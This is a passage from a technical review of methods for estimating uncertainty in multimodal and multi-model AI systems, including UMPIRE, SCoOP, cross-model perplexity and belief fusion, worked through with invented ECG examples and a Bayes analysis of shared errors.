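| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cross-modal | 0.75 | 0.72 | not available | not available | 0.62 |

Semantic entropy had its lowest AUROC on cross-modal cases for most models. Its good results on all three sources of uncertainty do not show that it can identify which source is present. If a score rises for a blurred photograph, a vague question or a mismatch between the two, the user cannot tell from the score whether to retake the photograph, rephrase the question or defer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared each source only with clean cases and did not test whether a score can distinguish the sources from one another.

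Some of the detection may also reflect answer length rather than uncertainty. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone separated uncertain images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, better than semantic entropy at 0.77. This model refused to answer 71 per cent of the uncertain-image questions and 3 per cent of the clean ones, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. After the team controlled for length, the best sampling-based score reached only 0.67. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it reached 0.51, close to guessing. Detection of question uncertainty was more reliable, with AUROCs above 0.60 on all nine models.

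In a second test, the team edited clean inputs and checked whether the score rose more often than it would from resampling alone. It did in 117 of 168 settings with edited images, 61 of 120 with edited questions and 16 of 40 with cross-modal edits. The last figure may be too low, because GPT-4o wrote the cross-modal edits and nobody checked that they created real ambiguity. When the team changed questions about computer-generated scenes so that several objects definitely fitted the description, scores responded clearly on both models tested.

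However, a higher score did not reliably accompany a new mistake. The change in score distinguished edits that turned a correct answer into a wrong one from other cases with a median AUROC of 0.60, while the score of the edited input alone reached 0.69. The current score is therefore more useful than its change for deciding whether to trust an answer.

### UMPIRE: the spread of answers and their probability

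A score for many modalities needs some way to use the input without a separate tool for each kind. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, use the multimodal model's own embeddings and probabilities. The method requires no training and has four steps:

1. Sample k answers to the same question.
2. Take the model's internal embedding of each answer and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute 1 − p for each answer, where p is the probability of the whole answer given the question and the image, audio or video. The authors call this incoherence, but it has nothing to do with the coherence of a reasoning chain.
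4. Stretch each embedding by exp(α(1 − p)) and measure the volume that the embeddings span.

The score V is the logarithm of this volume divided by k, and it splits into two terms:

V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Each row of Φ is the embedding of one answer, so ΦΦᵀ contains the cosine similarities between the answers. I is the identity matrix, and the small number ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. α is set so that the two terms have a similar scale on a sample of unlabelled questions.

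With two answers, the "volume" is the area of a parallelogram. The determinant is (1 + ε)² − s², where s is the cosine similarity. It shrinks almost to zero as the answers become more similar. The examples below are invented and use ε = 0.001 and α = 1.

| Sampled answers | s | Probabilities | Spread term | Probability term | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "atrial fibrillation", "AF" | 0.99 | 0.5, 0.4 | −0.96 | 0.55 | −0.41 |
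| "atrial fibrillation", "normal rhythm" | 0.60 | 0.5, 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| "normal rhythm" twice | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.95 | −1.55 | 0.05 | −1.50 |

The first two rows have the same probability term, so only the spread shows that the second contains two different diagnoses. The last row has the lowest uncertainty, and still would if the patient had atrial fibrillation. Lau and colleagues say that UMPIRE cannot detect an error that the model repeats with high probability.

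UMPIRE's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers averaged 0.80 on five image datasets and 0.85 on two audio datasets, and was 0.81 on one video dataset. Semantic entropy scored 0.77, 0.85 and 0.73. Over all eight datasets, UMPIRE averaged 0.818 and its closest competitor, Eigenscore, averaged 0.807, so the gain in ranking is small. The methods differed more in calibration. After the scores were rescaled with unlabelled data, the average ECE was 0.075 for UMPIRE, 0.214 for semantic entropy and 0.232 for Eigenscore. The image results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023, and may not carry over to current systems.

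UMPIRE needs only a few sampled answers per question. On one image dataset, its AUROC was 0.849 with two answers, 0.867 with five and 0.876 with fifty, while the best single-answer method reached 0.633. Using five answers took about one second per question, compared with 0.23 seconds for one.

The UMPIRE paper tests whether the score uses the image by keeping the answers fixed and recomputing the score with a noisy image, a black image and no image. UMPIRE's AUROC fell, while Eigenscore, which measures only the spread of the embeddings, hardly changed. The image therefore affects UMPIRE mainly through p, which language habits also affect. An answer such as "normal" in the earlier example, whose probability is 0.90 with the tracing and 0.88 without it, would still get a low uncertainty score.

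For closed models, Lau and colleagues ran the answers through a second, open model to get the embeddings and probabilities. To measure how much this worsens the results, they treated LLaVA-1.5-13B as if it were closed and tried six substitutes on 3,000 questions. The table shows three of the substitutes.

| Model that computes the score | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, spread alone | AUROC, probability alone |
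|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B itself | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.875 | 0.028 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.863 | 0.112 | 0.861 | 0.836 |
| BakLLaVA-v1 | 0.840 | 0.206 | 0.863 | 0.724 |

AUROC stayed between 0.840 and 0.875 for all six substitutes, but the ECE rose from 0.026 to as much as 0.206. The ECE rose because of the probability term. With a substitute, this term estimates the chance that an answer from the original model differs from an answer from the substitute, so it mixes the original model's uncertainty with disagreement between the two. Recalibrating on a small set of labelled answers brought the ECE down to between 0.022 and 0.052. The paper recommends substitutes mainly for ranking. Even for ranking, the spread alone did better than the full score with four of the six substitutes, which suggests leaving out the probability term unless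 the substitute is closely related to the original.

### Altering several modalities at once

*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets varied answers by changing the input while trying to preserve its meaning, whereas UMPIRE relies on randomness in the model. It rephrases text, blurs or rotates images, changes the volume or pitch of audio, drops video frames and jitters the points of 3D scans. It changes the different modalities together, and more strongly with each version of the input. The score is the semantic entropy of the answers divided by its maximum. For example, five answers split three to two have an entropy of 0.67, and dividing by the maximum, log 5 = 1.61, gives a score of 0.42.

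Changing two modalities worked better than changing one, as these AUROCs for detecting wrong answers show.

| Task | No change | Text only | Other modality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions | 0.516 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.554 |
| Audio descriptions | 0.509 | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.567 |
| 3D scans | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

The pattern is consistent, but the best results here are still not far above guessing. Results on other datasets ranged from 0.511 for generating 3D shapes from photographs to 0.777 for audio descriptions, and AUROC was 0.590 for chest X-rays. Edits that altered the meaning, such as cropping a video, did worse because the change in meaning gave the answers good reason to vary. Increasing the number of versions from five to ten did not help on the video questions, where AUROC went from 0.554 to 0.549.

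Zhang and colleagues recommend changing all modalities together, which gives the best single score but doesn't show which modality the uncertainty came from. Changing one at a time would be more useful for deciding whether to retake the image or rephrase the question. If the answers vary only when the photograph changes, the photograph is probably the source of the uncertainty. Neither Uncertainty-o nor VLM-UQBench tests this method for deciding what to do next.

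### Comparing models with people's probabilities

A single right or wrong answer cannot show whether a confidence of 0.7 was reasonable. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) instead collects people's own probability estimates. Four expert annotators watched videos about ten events, such as the Notre-Dame fire, and estimated how likely each of a set of claims was to be true given the video. They made 2,526 judgements and marked whether the sound, the picture or both had informed each one. In a pilot, agreement between annotators was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

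CLUE, a model with 3 billion parameters, comes close to measuring confidence in a modality directly, because its target is what the recording supports and not what is true in the world. It spreads its prediction over 100 confidence levels and reports the weighted average. Its mean squared error against human judgements was 0.078 for video, 0.084 for audio and 0.079 for both together. Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model without this training, had errors of 0.141, 0.143 and 0.152. CLUE is clearly better, but its typical miss is still about 28 percentage points (the square root of 0.08). A version that writes its probability as text did better on audio, with an error of 0.034. For audio and video, the training labels came from larger AI models, whose misjudgements CLUE may have learned.

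### Discounting sources that conflict

Once each modality has a confidence, a system has to combine them, and confident sources may contradict each other. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, a paper for the AISTATS 2025 conference, address this with belief functions. Each source divides a total of 1 between beliefs b in the possible answers and an uncommitted part u. The conflict between two sources depends on how far apart their probabilities are and how committed both are:

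conflict = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k| × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

Here p and q are the two sources' probabilities for each answer, with u shared equally among the answers. A source's reliability η is the product of (1 − conflict) over all the other sources. The method then moves belief into the uncommitted part:

b′ = ηb and u′ = 1 − η + ηu

Finally, it averages the sources. For two sources, the combined uncertainty is the harmonic mean of their uncertainties, 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂). In the invented cases below, the first source assigns 0.8 to atrial fibrillation and 0.1 to a normal rhythm, so its uncertainty u₁ is the remaining 0.1.

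| Second source (fibrillation / normal / uncommitted) | Conflict | Combined u without discounting | Combined u with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Without discounting, two sources that completely contradict each other leave no more uncertainty than two that agree. Dempster's rule, an older method, can do worse. If one source assigns a belief of 0.99 to A and 0.01 to C, and the other assigns 0.99 to B and 0.01 to C, the rule assigns C a belief of 1. In that case, discounting leaves 0.99 of the belief uncommitted, or 0.69 if the discounting is weaker.

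The method was tested by replacing one modality of a sample with data from a different class and checking whether uncertainty rose. Its AUROC for detecting the replacement was 1.00, 0.80 and 0.71 on three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.51 and 0.35 for ordinary averaging. On the other two datasets, its AUROC was only 0.57 and 0.53, because at least one modality was already very uncertain and the formula found little conflict. The method did not reduce classification accuracy.

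When two sources conflict, discounting cannot identify which is wrong, and it reduces the belief from both. With three sources, it favours the majority. If two sources agree and each has a conflict of 0.57 with the third, the two keep 43 per cent of their belief and the third keeps 19 per cent. This helps when the third source is a corrupted image, but does harm when the other two make the same mistake.

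### Reducing several confidences to one

Many systems instead summarise the confidences with a simple rule. Suppose a system is asked one question about the heart rhythm and another about a heart valve, and confidence is 0.55 for the ECG, 0.95 for the ultrasound report and 0.90 for the history. The last rule in the table gives a weight of 0.8 to the ECG for the rhythm question and to the ultrasound report for the valve question. For each question, the other two modalities get a weight of 0.1 each.

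| Rule | Rhythm | Valve | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | Any weakness outside the best modality |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | One bad reading among several good ones |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.55 | Whether the weak modality matters, and whether others are weak too |
| Weighted by relevance | 0.63 | 0.91 | A bad reading in a modality with too little weight |

HetMedAgent uses the maximum, which is the hardest choice to defend for the rhythm question. The minimum is safer, but it sends the valve question for review because of a poor ECG that hardly matters. Relevance weighting handles both questions if the weights are right. *PROVE* (2026) applies similar reasoning within a single image. It scores only the region the model has selected, because averaging over every patch mixes evidence about the background with evidence about the object in question. If the model selects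 the wrong region, the score applies to the wrong part of the image.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of two confidences that a model states, one for what it sees and one for its reasoning. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.5, so the lower confidence dominates. Belief averaging applies the same formula to uncertainties, so the more confident source dominates instead. The stated visual confidence is a doubtful input, since *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that it often barely changes when the written analysis of the image changes.

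All these rules assume that a given confidence means the same thing in every modality. CLUE had an ECE of 0.190 on audio and 0.085 on video, so equal confidence scores from the two may not be equally reliable, and a maximum or minimum may pick a modality only because its confidence scores tend to be high or low. Calibrating each modality separately would reduce this problem but would not help with contradictions. If the ECG model reports a normal rhythm at 0.95 and another model reports fibrillation from a pulse recording at 0.95, all four rules return 0.95.

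## Disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty

If two models read the same ECG and one reports a normal rhythm while the other reports atrial fibrillation, at least one is wrong, and the system can send the case to a person without knowing which. Specialist models that receive different inputs can differ without either being wrong. In HetMedAgent, for example, a patient's ECG shows a normal rhythm while the ultrasound shows a left ventricle that relaxes poorly.

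Embeddings are poorly suited to telling these two situations apart because they mostly capture what a text is about. "Normal rhythm" and "atrial fibrillation" both describe a heart rhythm, so their embeddings may be closer together than those of "normal rhythm" and "left ventricle relaxes poorly", even though only the two rhythms are incompatible. HetMedAgent's conflict score uses embeddings to compare findings from different inputs. An entailment model would suit the task better because it estimates the probabilities that one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Findings about different parts of the heart would mostly count as "neither", and the system could add up only the contradictions.

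Another solution is to have all the specialists answer the same question, as in the knee system. They can still differ for good reasons, since an MRI scan may show damage that an X-ray does not. The methods in the rest of this section avoid this problem by giving every model the same question and input.

### A model's own variation and its distance from other models

Self-consistency fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample. To catch such errors, Hamidieh and colleagues start from an imaginary ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. If a real model's answers resemble each other much more than they resemble the ideal model's answers, its consistency is misleading. Nobody has the ideal model, so they replace it with the average over a pool of other models. With s for the cosine similarity of two answers, this gives three quantities:

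AU = 1 − average s among the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average s between the model's answers and the other models' answers

EU = TU − AU

AU, EU and TU stand for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. In the invented examples below, models A and B each answer ten times, and the answers "atrial fibrillation" (AF) and "normal rhythm" have a similarity of 0.3. The scores are for model A.

| Model A's answers | Model B's answers | AU | TU | EU |
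|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AF | 10 AF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 AF | 10 normal | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 AF, 5 normal | 5 AF, 5 normal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 8 AF, 2 normal | 10 AF | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

When each model is consistent but the two give different answers, AU is 0 and only comparing them reveals a problem. When both models' answers vary in the same way, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The last row shows that EU can be negative, which happens when the other model consistently gives the answer that model A gives only most of the time. A negative number is hard to interpret as an amount of missing knowledge, so EU is better understood as a correction to AU.

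Hamidieh and colleagues present TU as the sum of AU and EU, but AU cancels out, leaving the average distance between one model's answers and the other models' answers. With several models, this works like a soft majority vote. If four models answer AF and a fifth answers "normal rhythm", the fifth has a TU of 0.70 when compared with the other four, and each of the four has a TU of 0.175. The score therefore gives the dissenting model a higher uncertainty, whether or not it is right. If all five make the same mistake, every TU is 0.

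### Results on ten text tasks

The main study used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The ten tasks included seven sets of questions, school mathematics, translation from German and one-sentence news summaries. To keep the sampling budgets equal, AU used ten answers from one model and TU used two from each of the five. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

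| Task | AU | EU | TU | Gain of TU over AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 | 0.15 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.14 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 | 0.02 |

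TU did better than AU in 42 of the 50 combinations of model and task. The individual figures are imprecise, though, because Hamidieh and colleagues used only 100 prompts per task. On CoQA, the models were right 93 to 97 per cent of the time, so each AUROC depends on three to seven wrong answers. Translation has the same problem, and the paper's tables are also inconsistent for that task. One implies an average AUROC of about 0.87 for TU, while another gives 0.384.

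The gain is smaller when the scores are used to decide which questions to answer. On HotpotQA, accuracy is about 63 per cent if the system answers every question. If it answers only the 80 per cent with the lowest uncertainty scores, accuracy rises to 66.2 per cent with AU and 69.2 per cent with TU, while a perfect ranking would give about 79 per cent. TU therefore roughly doubles the improvement from AU but achieves less than half of the possible gain.

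Comparing a model with others is most useful where self-consistency fails. Among the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than correct ones, and the difference faded as AU rose. Some earlier methods save money by querying a second model only when the first model's answers vary. These results suggest that this rule skips the cases where a second model would help most.

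Sampling more answers from one model helps less than using several models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, raising the number of Mistral's answers from 5 to 20 increased the AUROC of AU from 0.71 to 0.76. A single answer from each of the five models gave a TU with an AUROC of 0.87, and two answers from each gave 0.85. All five models showed this pattern, so nearly all the benefit seems to come from using different models.

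Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose substantially for GPT-4o, from 0.59 to 0.70. It rose from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### When a difference is a sign of error

Disagreement between models indicates errors best when there is only one correct answer. When several models are asked for the capital of a country, the correct answers are all the same city, while incorrect answers tend to vary. A news article has many acceptable summaries, so two good summaries can differ more than two answers to a factual question.

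To check this explanation, the study measured how much the models' correct answers overlap. Redundancy is the number of questions that two models both get right divided by the number that at least one gets right, averaged over all pairs. Complementarity is how much accuracy would rise above that of the best model if one could always pick a model that was right, when there is one. Suppose that, out of ten questions, model A answers questions 1 to 6 correctly and model B answers questions 1 to 5 and 7 correctly. Their redundancy is 5/7 ≈ 0.71 and their complementarity is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Across the tasks, the AUROC of EU correlated at 0.72 with redundancy and at −0.72 with complementarity.

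When only one model answers correctly, the others' wrong alternatives make the correct answer look doubtful, so combining models that succeed on different questions can help less than one might expect. Qwen was by far the best summariser, with an accuracy of 48 per cent against 20 per cent or less for the others. For Qwen's summaries, EU had an AUROC of 0.31, so disagreement with the other models was more common when Qwen was right. The same thing happened with Llama, the most accurate of the five at school mathematics, where replacing AU with TU lowered AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. The average gain on summaries in the table above came from the weaker models.

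Hamidieh and colleagues therefore set three conditions for the comparison models:

- They should cover the plausible answers to a question.
- They should differ from the model under test and from each other. Copies of one model with noise added to its weights helped less than models from other developers.
- Each should count in proportion to its reliability. Equal weights make sense only if the models are about equally good.

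Models of similar size from different developers come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but the conditions are not strict. On TriviaQA, TU still did better than AU when the model under test was Qwen2.5-32B and the comparison models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Going from two models to three generally brought the largest improvement.

The similarity measure also matters. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the probability that one answer implies the other, the AUROC of TU on TriviaQA rose for all five models, for example from 0.815 to 0.885 for Mistral. AU hardly changed. Embeddings apparently treat some incompatible answers from different models as similar. Entailment would still be a poor measure for specialists with different inputs, because two unrelated findings do not imply each other and would count as disagreement. The probability of contradiction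 would suit specialists better.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

A second model can also assess an answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) pass the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and record the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. The method is "label-free" because it needs no questions with known answers. In their example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns "1942" a low probability.

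For an answer of T tokens to which the verifier assigns probabilities q₁ to q_T, cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log q_t)

This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. HetMedAgent uses the same geometric mean as a specialist's confidence, but computes it with the model that wrote the text. Cross-model entropy (CME) comes from the same calculation. It is the average entropy of the verifier's predictions at each position in the answer:

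CME = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) log q_t(v)

Here v runs over every token that the verifier could have generated at position t. CMP measures how unlikely the answer is under the verifier's probabilities, and CME measures how uncertain the verifier's predictions are at those positions. For example, suppose the first model answers B to a multiple-choice question and the verifier divides its probability among four options.

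| Verifier's probabilities for A, B, C, D | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 100 | 0.17 |

CMP rises as the verifier moves from agreement to contradiction. CME is the same whether the verifier is sure of B or sure of A, so it cannot detect a confident contradiction in a single-token answer. It has some chance in longer answers, because a strange token can make the verifier unsure of what comes next.

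This method takes less compute than generating a second answer, because a model can process an existing answer in a single pass but must generate a new answer one token at a time. Gorbett and Jana tested seven small text models, from 270 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. The table gives average AUROCs for the pairs in which the verifier was more accurate than the first model by over 5 percentage points. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

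| Signal | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own token entropy | none | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| CMP | one pass | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | one pass | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Prompting the verifier to judge the answer | one pass | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Comparing with the verifier's own answer | one more answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
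| Semantic entropy of the first model | ten more answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

CMP's advantage over the first model's own entropy is largest on MMLU. In one pair, OLMo-7B's own entropy scored 0.503, no better than guessing, while CMP with Qwen-7B as verifier scored 0.896. On trivia questions without a source text, however, the first model's own entropy did slightly better than CMP and required no extra computation.

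The table also includes a simple alternative, which is to have the second model answer the question and check whether the two answers match. This gave a higher AUROC than CMP and CME on all four benchmarks. The gap is large on GSM8K, probably because a faulty calculation can look plausible token by token, while a fresh attempt arrives at a different number. Gorbett and Jana reply that generating another answer can take one or two orders of magnitude more computation. That is a good argument for GSM8K, where answers ran to as many as 256 tokens, but a weaker one for MMLU and TriviaQA, where the limits were 5 and 8 tokens. Matching gives only a yes or no, however, so a hospital could not adjust it to review a tenth of cases instead of a third.

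CMP depends on the verifier not sharing the first model's mistakes. For one pair on MMLU, average CMP was nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both were wrong. On TriviaQA with source text, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were almost equally accurate, and using Qwen to check Mistral gave an AUROC of 0.421, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. A more accurate verifier helped on that benchmark but made no clear difference on MMLU, where verifiers of the same size as the first model but from a different family often worked very well. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiments don't show whether a small, cheap model can check a stronger one, as many users would want.

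Another weakness is that a verifier's probabilities depend on wording. A verifier that would answer "atrial fibrillation" may give "AF" a low probability, although both terms name the same diagnosis. The UMPIRE tests described earlier also call for caution, because a substitute model's probabilities sometimes ranked answers much worse than the original model's own.

### SCoOP: pooling the answers of vision-language models

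Neither of these studies used images. Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2026), in *SCoOP*, combine several vision-language models that all receive the same image and the same multiple-choice question. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers from each model k and compute the share p_k of its answers that go to each option.
2. Compute the entropy H_k of these shares.
3. Give each model a weight proportional to 1/H_k, so that consistent models count for more.
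4. Average the shares with these weights, choose the option with the highest result, and use the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score.

In formulas:

w_k = (1/H_k) / Σ (1/H_j)

p = Σ w_k p_k

U = −Σ p log p / log J

J is the number of options, and dividing by log J puts the score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, two models are each sampled three times on what a truck will do next. One model answers "stop" once and "keep moving" twice. The other answers "turn left", "turn right" and "keep moving" once each. Their entropies are 0.64 and 1.10, which gives weights of 0.63 and 0.37. "Keep moving" has the highest weighted total, 0.63 × 2/3 + 0.37 × 1/3 = 0.54. With five options, the uncertainty score is 0.73.

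The entropy of the average already includes the disagreement between models, as in the standard formula for total uncertainty. *CoE*, a related measure for systems of several language models, separately computes the semantic entropy within each model and the models' divergence from their average, then adds the two.

Yu and colleagues compared SCoOP with two simpler rules. Majority voting gives each model one vote and uses the entropy of the votes, while naive selection uses the answer and entropy of the most consistent model. The results below are for three models with 72 to 78 billion parameters on 952 illustrated science questions from ScienceQA. The last column shows the area under the curve of accuracy as the system rejects more of its uncertain answers, where higher is better.

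| Method | AUROC | Area under rejection–accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|
| SCoOP | 0.866 | 0.907 |
| Average of the three models separately | 0.789 | 0.853 |
| Majority voting | 0.757 | 0.840 |
| Naive selection | 0.732 | 0.818 |

SCoOP is clearly ahead of both rules, and it kept its lead with smaller models and with two to five models at a time. Its accuracy was similar to theirs. Its score was much weaker on harder questions. When every model was right less than half the time, SCoOP with four models reached an AUROC of 0.667 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, and 0.608 on MMBench, a test of visual understanding. Majority voting scored 0.583 and 0.532.

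Part of SCoOP's lead over majority voting comes from its finer-grained score. With three models, the votes can split only three to none, two to one, or one each, so the voting score has just three values and cannot rank cases that have the same split. SCoOP uses thirty answers and can draw much finer distinctions. Testing its main idea would require a comparison with an equally weighted average of the same thirty answers. Neither of the two rules is that average, so we don't know how much the weights contribute.

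The weights are open to doubt. A model that gives the same answer ten times has an entropy of 0, so Yu and colleagues use a constant of one millionth to avoid computing 1/0. If this constant replaces the zero, the model gets about 300,000 times the weight of one that gives the same answer nine times out of ten. The following invented cases have two options, AF and normal rhythm.

| Model A | Model B | Weights | Uncertainty with SCoOP | Uncertainty with equal weights |
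|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AF | 10 normal | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 AF | 9 normal, 1 AF | almost 1 and almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 9 AF, 1 normal | 9 normal, 1 AF | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models contradict each other almost completely in all three cases, but a single changed sample makes SCoOP report no uncertainty in the middle one. In the same way, one model whose samples all agree could outweigh four others, even though a comparison between models should detect those that repeat a wrong answer. Setting a minimum entropy, for instance 0.3, would prevent this.

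A model's habit of choosing one letter in multiple-choice questions makes it look consistent and can make it agree or disagree with other models for reasons unrelated to the image. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a model that chose option A in 81 per cent of its replies when the options were in their original order. The study moved the options to different letters, and a system that pools answers could do the same between samples.

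### What each method requires

| Method | Needed from the model under test | Needed from the other models | Work per question in the main tests | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU alone | text | nothing | 10 answers | free text |
| TU | text | text | 10 answers (2 from each of 5 models) | free text |
| CMP or CME | text | token probabilities | 1 answer and 1 pass | free text or multiple choice |
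| Matching two answers | text | text | 2 answers | short answers |
| SCoOP | text | text | 10 answers per model | multiple choice |

None of these methods requires access to the internals of the model under test, so all of them can check a commercial model available only through an interface. CMP and CME need a verifier that exposes its token probabilities, usually an open model. When the input includes an image, the verifier must also be able to process it, or it can judge only whether the answer sounds plausible.

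Running time depends on the number of models and the hardware as well as the number of answers. In the tests by Hamidieh and colleagues, a run on TriviaQA took 244 seconds with ten answers from one model and 392 seconds with two answers from each of five, because a single graphics processor had to load the five models in turn. With five processors in parallel, the five-model run took about 78 seconds. SCoOP's pooling adds little to the models' answering time. With three models, the median time per question was 1.45 seconds without pooling and 1.58 seconds with it.

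For an ECG with a short list of possible rhythms, the matching method seems the sensible first choice. It takes little compute, needs only text and did well in the one comparison that included it. TU is the natural extension when answers are longer or more than two models are available.

### Evidence from newer multimodal models

All three methods date from 2026 but were tested on older or smaller models. The strongest commercial models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and SCoOP uses open vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. Two studies of newer multimodal models are indirectly relevant.

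Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, collected answers from several open vision-language models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and GLM 4.6V, and selected the answer whose model was most confident. They tried 34 measures of confidence, 24 groups of models and 20 datasets. A suitable measure often made the group more accurate than its best member, but a measure that worked for one group or dataset could fail on another, and some groups did worse than their best member. Changing the prompt to request short answers also changed the results. Smith and Ferrie recommend selecting among answers in this way only when the conditions of use are known precisely, and they suggest starting with several answers from one strong model. They measured the accuracy of the chosen answer, not whether disagreement predicts errors. But SCoOP's weights also depend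 on comparing confidence across models, which was unreliable in this study.

The other study, *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026), tested commercial models through their ordinary chat interfaces. It showed eye-test charts to versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. Most of the charts contained 61 copies of the letter E, each turned in one of four directions, and the models had to report the direction of each. In fast mode, the models' accuracy ranged from 43.0 per cent for Gemini to 97.0 per cent for GPT.

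On charts where every E pointed the same way, the models gave the same direction for all 61 letters in 96 to 100 per cent of trials, so this consistency was useless for finding errors. Comparing the models revealed much more, partly because their mistakes differed. Claude's errors were mostly "down", while those of Grok and Gemini were mostly "right". Each model's rate of agreement with the majority answer was almost identical to its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.998 across the eight combinations of model and mode. Gemini in fast mode, for example, agreed with the majority on 44.2 per cent of letters and was right on 43.0 per cent. This suggests that agreement can show which *model* to trust when the correct answers are unknown, although there were only eight data points and each model's own answers counted towards the majority.

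Agreement between models doesn't necessarily show which individual answers to trust, and a simple rule based on it would have required a lot of human review here. All four models gave the same direction for only 31.8 per cent of letters in fast mode and 43.8 per cent in the slower reasoning mode. A system that escalated every disagreement would have sent more than two-thirds of the letters in fast mode to a person, although GPT alone was right on 97 per cent.

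## Why models can agree and be wrong

When two models give the same answer, they may both be right or they may have made the same mistake. Agreement is strong evidence of correctness only if shared mistakes are rare, and Bayes' rule shows how much the strength of that evidence changes with the rate of shared mistakes.

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. Before B answers, the odds that A is right are 4 to 1. If B gives the same answer, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by

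P(B agrees if A is right) / P(B agrees if A is wrong)

If the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, B agrees with A 80 per cent of the time when A is right and 6.7 per cent of the time (0.2 × 1/3) when A is wrong. Agreement is therefore 12 times as likely when A is right, which raises the odds that A is right from 4:1 to 48:1, or about 98 per cent.

Now suppose both models are wrong on 12 per cent of the questions, instead of the 4 per cent that independence would produce, and choose the same wrong option in two thirds of those cases. B then agrees with A 90 per cent of the time when A is right and 40 per cent of the time when A is wrong. The ratio of these two rates falls to 2.25, and the odds that an agreed answer is right fall to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent.

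| Share of questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong, same option | 1.3% | 8% |
| Both wrong, different options | 2.7% | 4% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98% | 90% |

In the second case, the answers the models agree on are wrong about five times as often, although each model is as accurate as before. The models also agree more often, on 80 per cent of questions instead of 65, so anyone tracking only the rate of agreement would think the system had improved.

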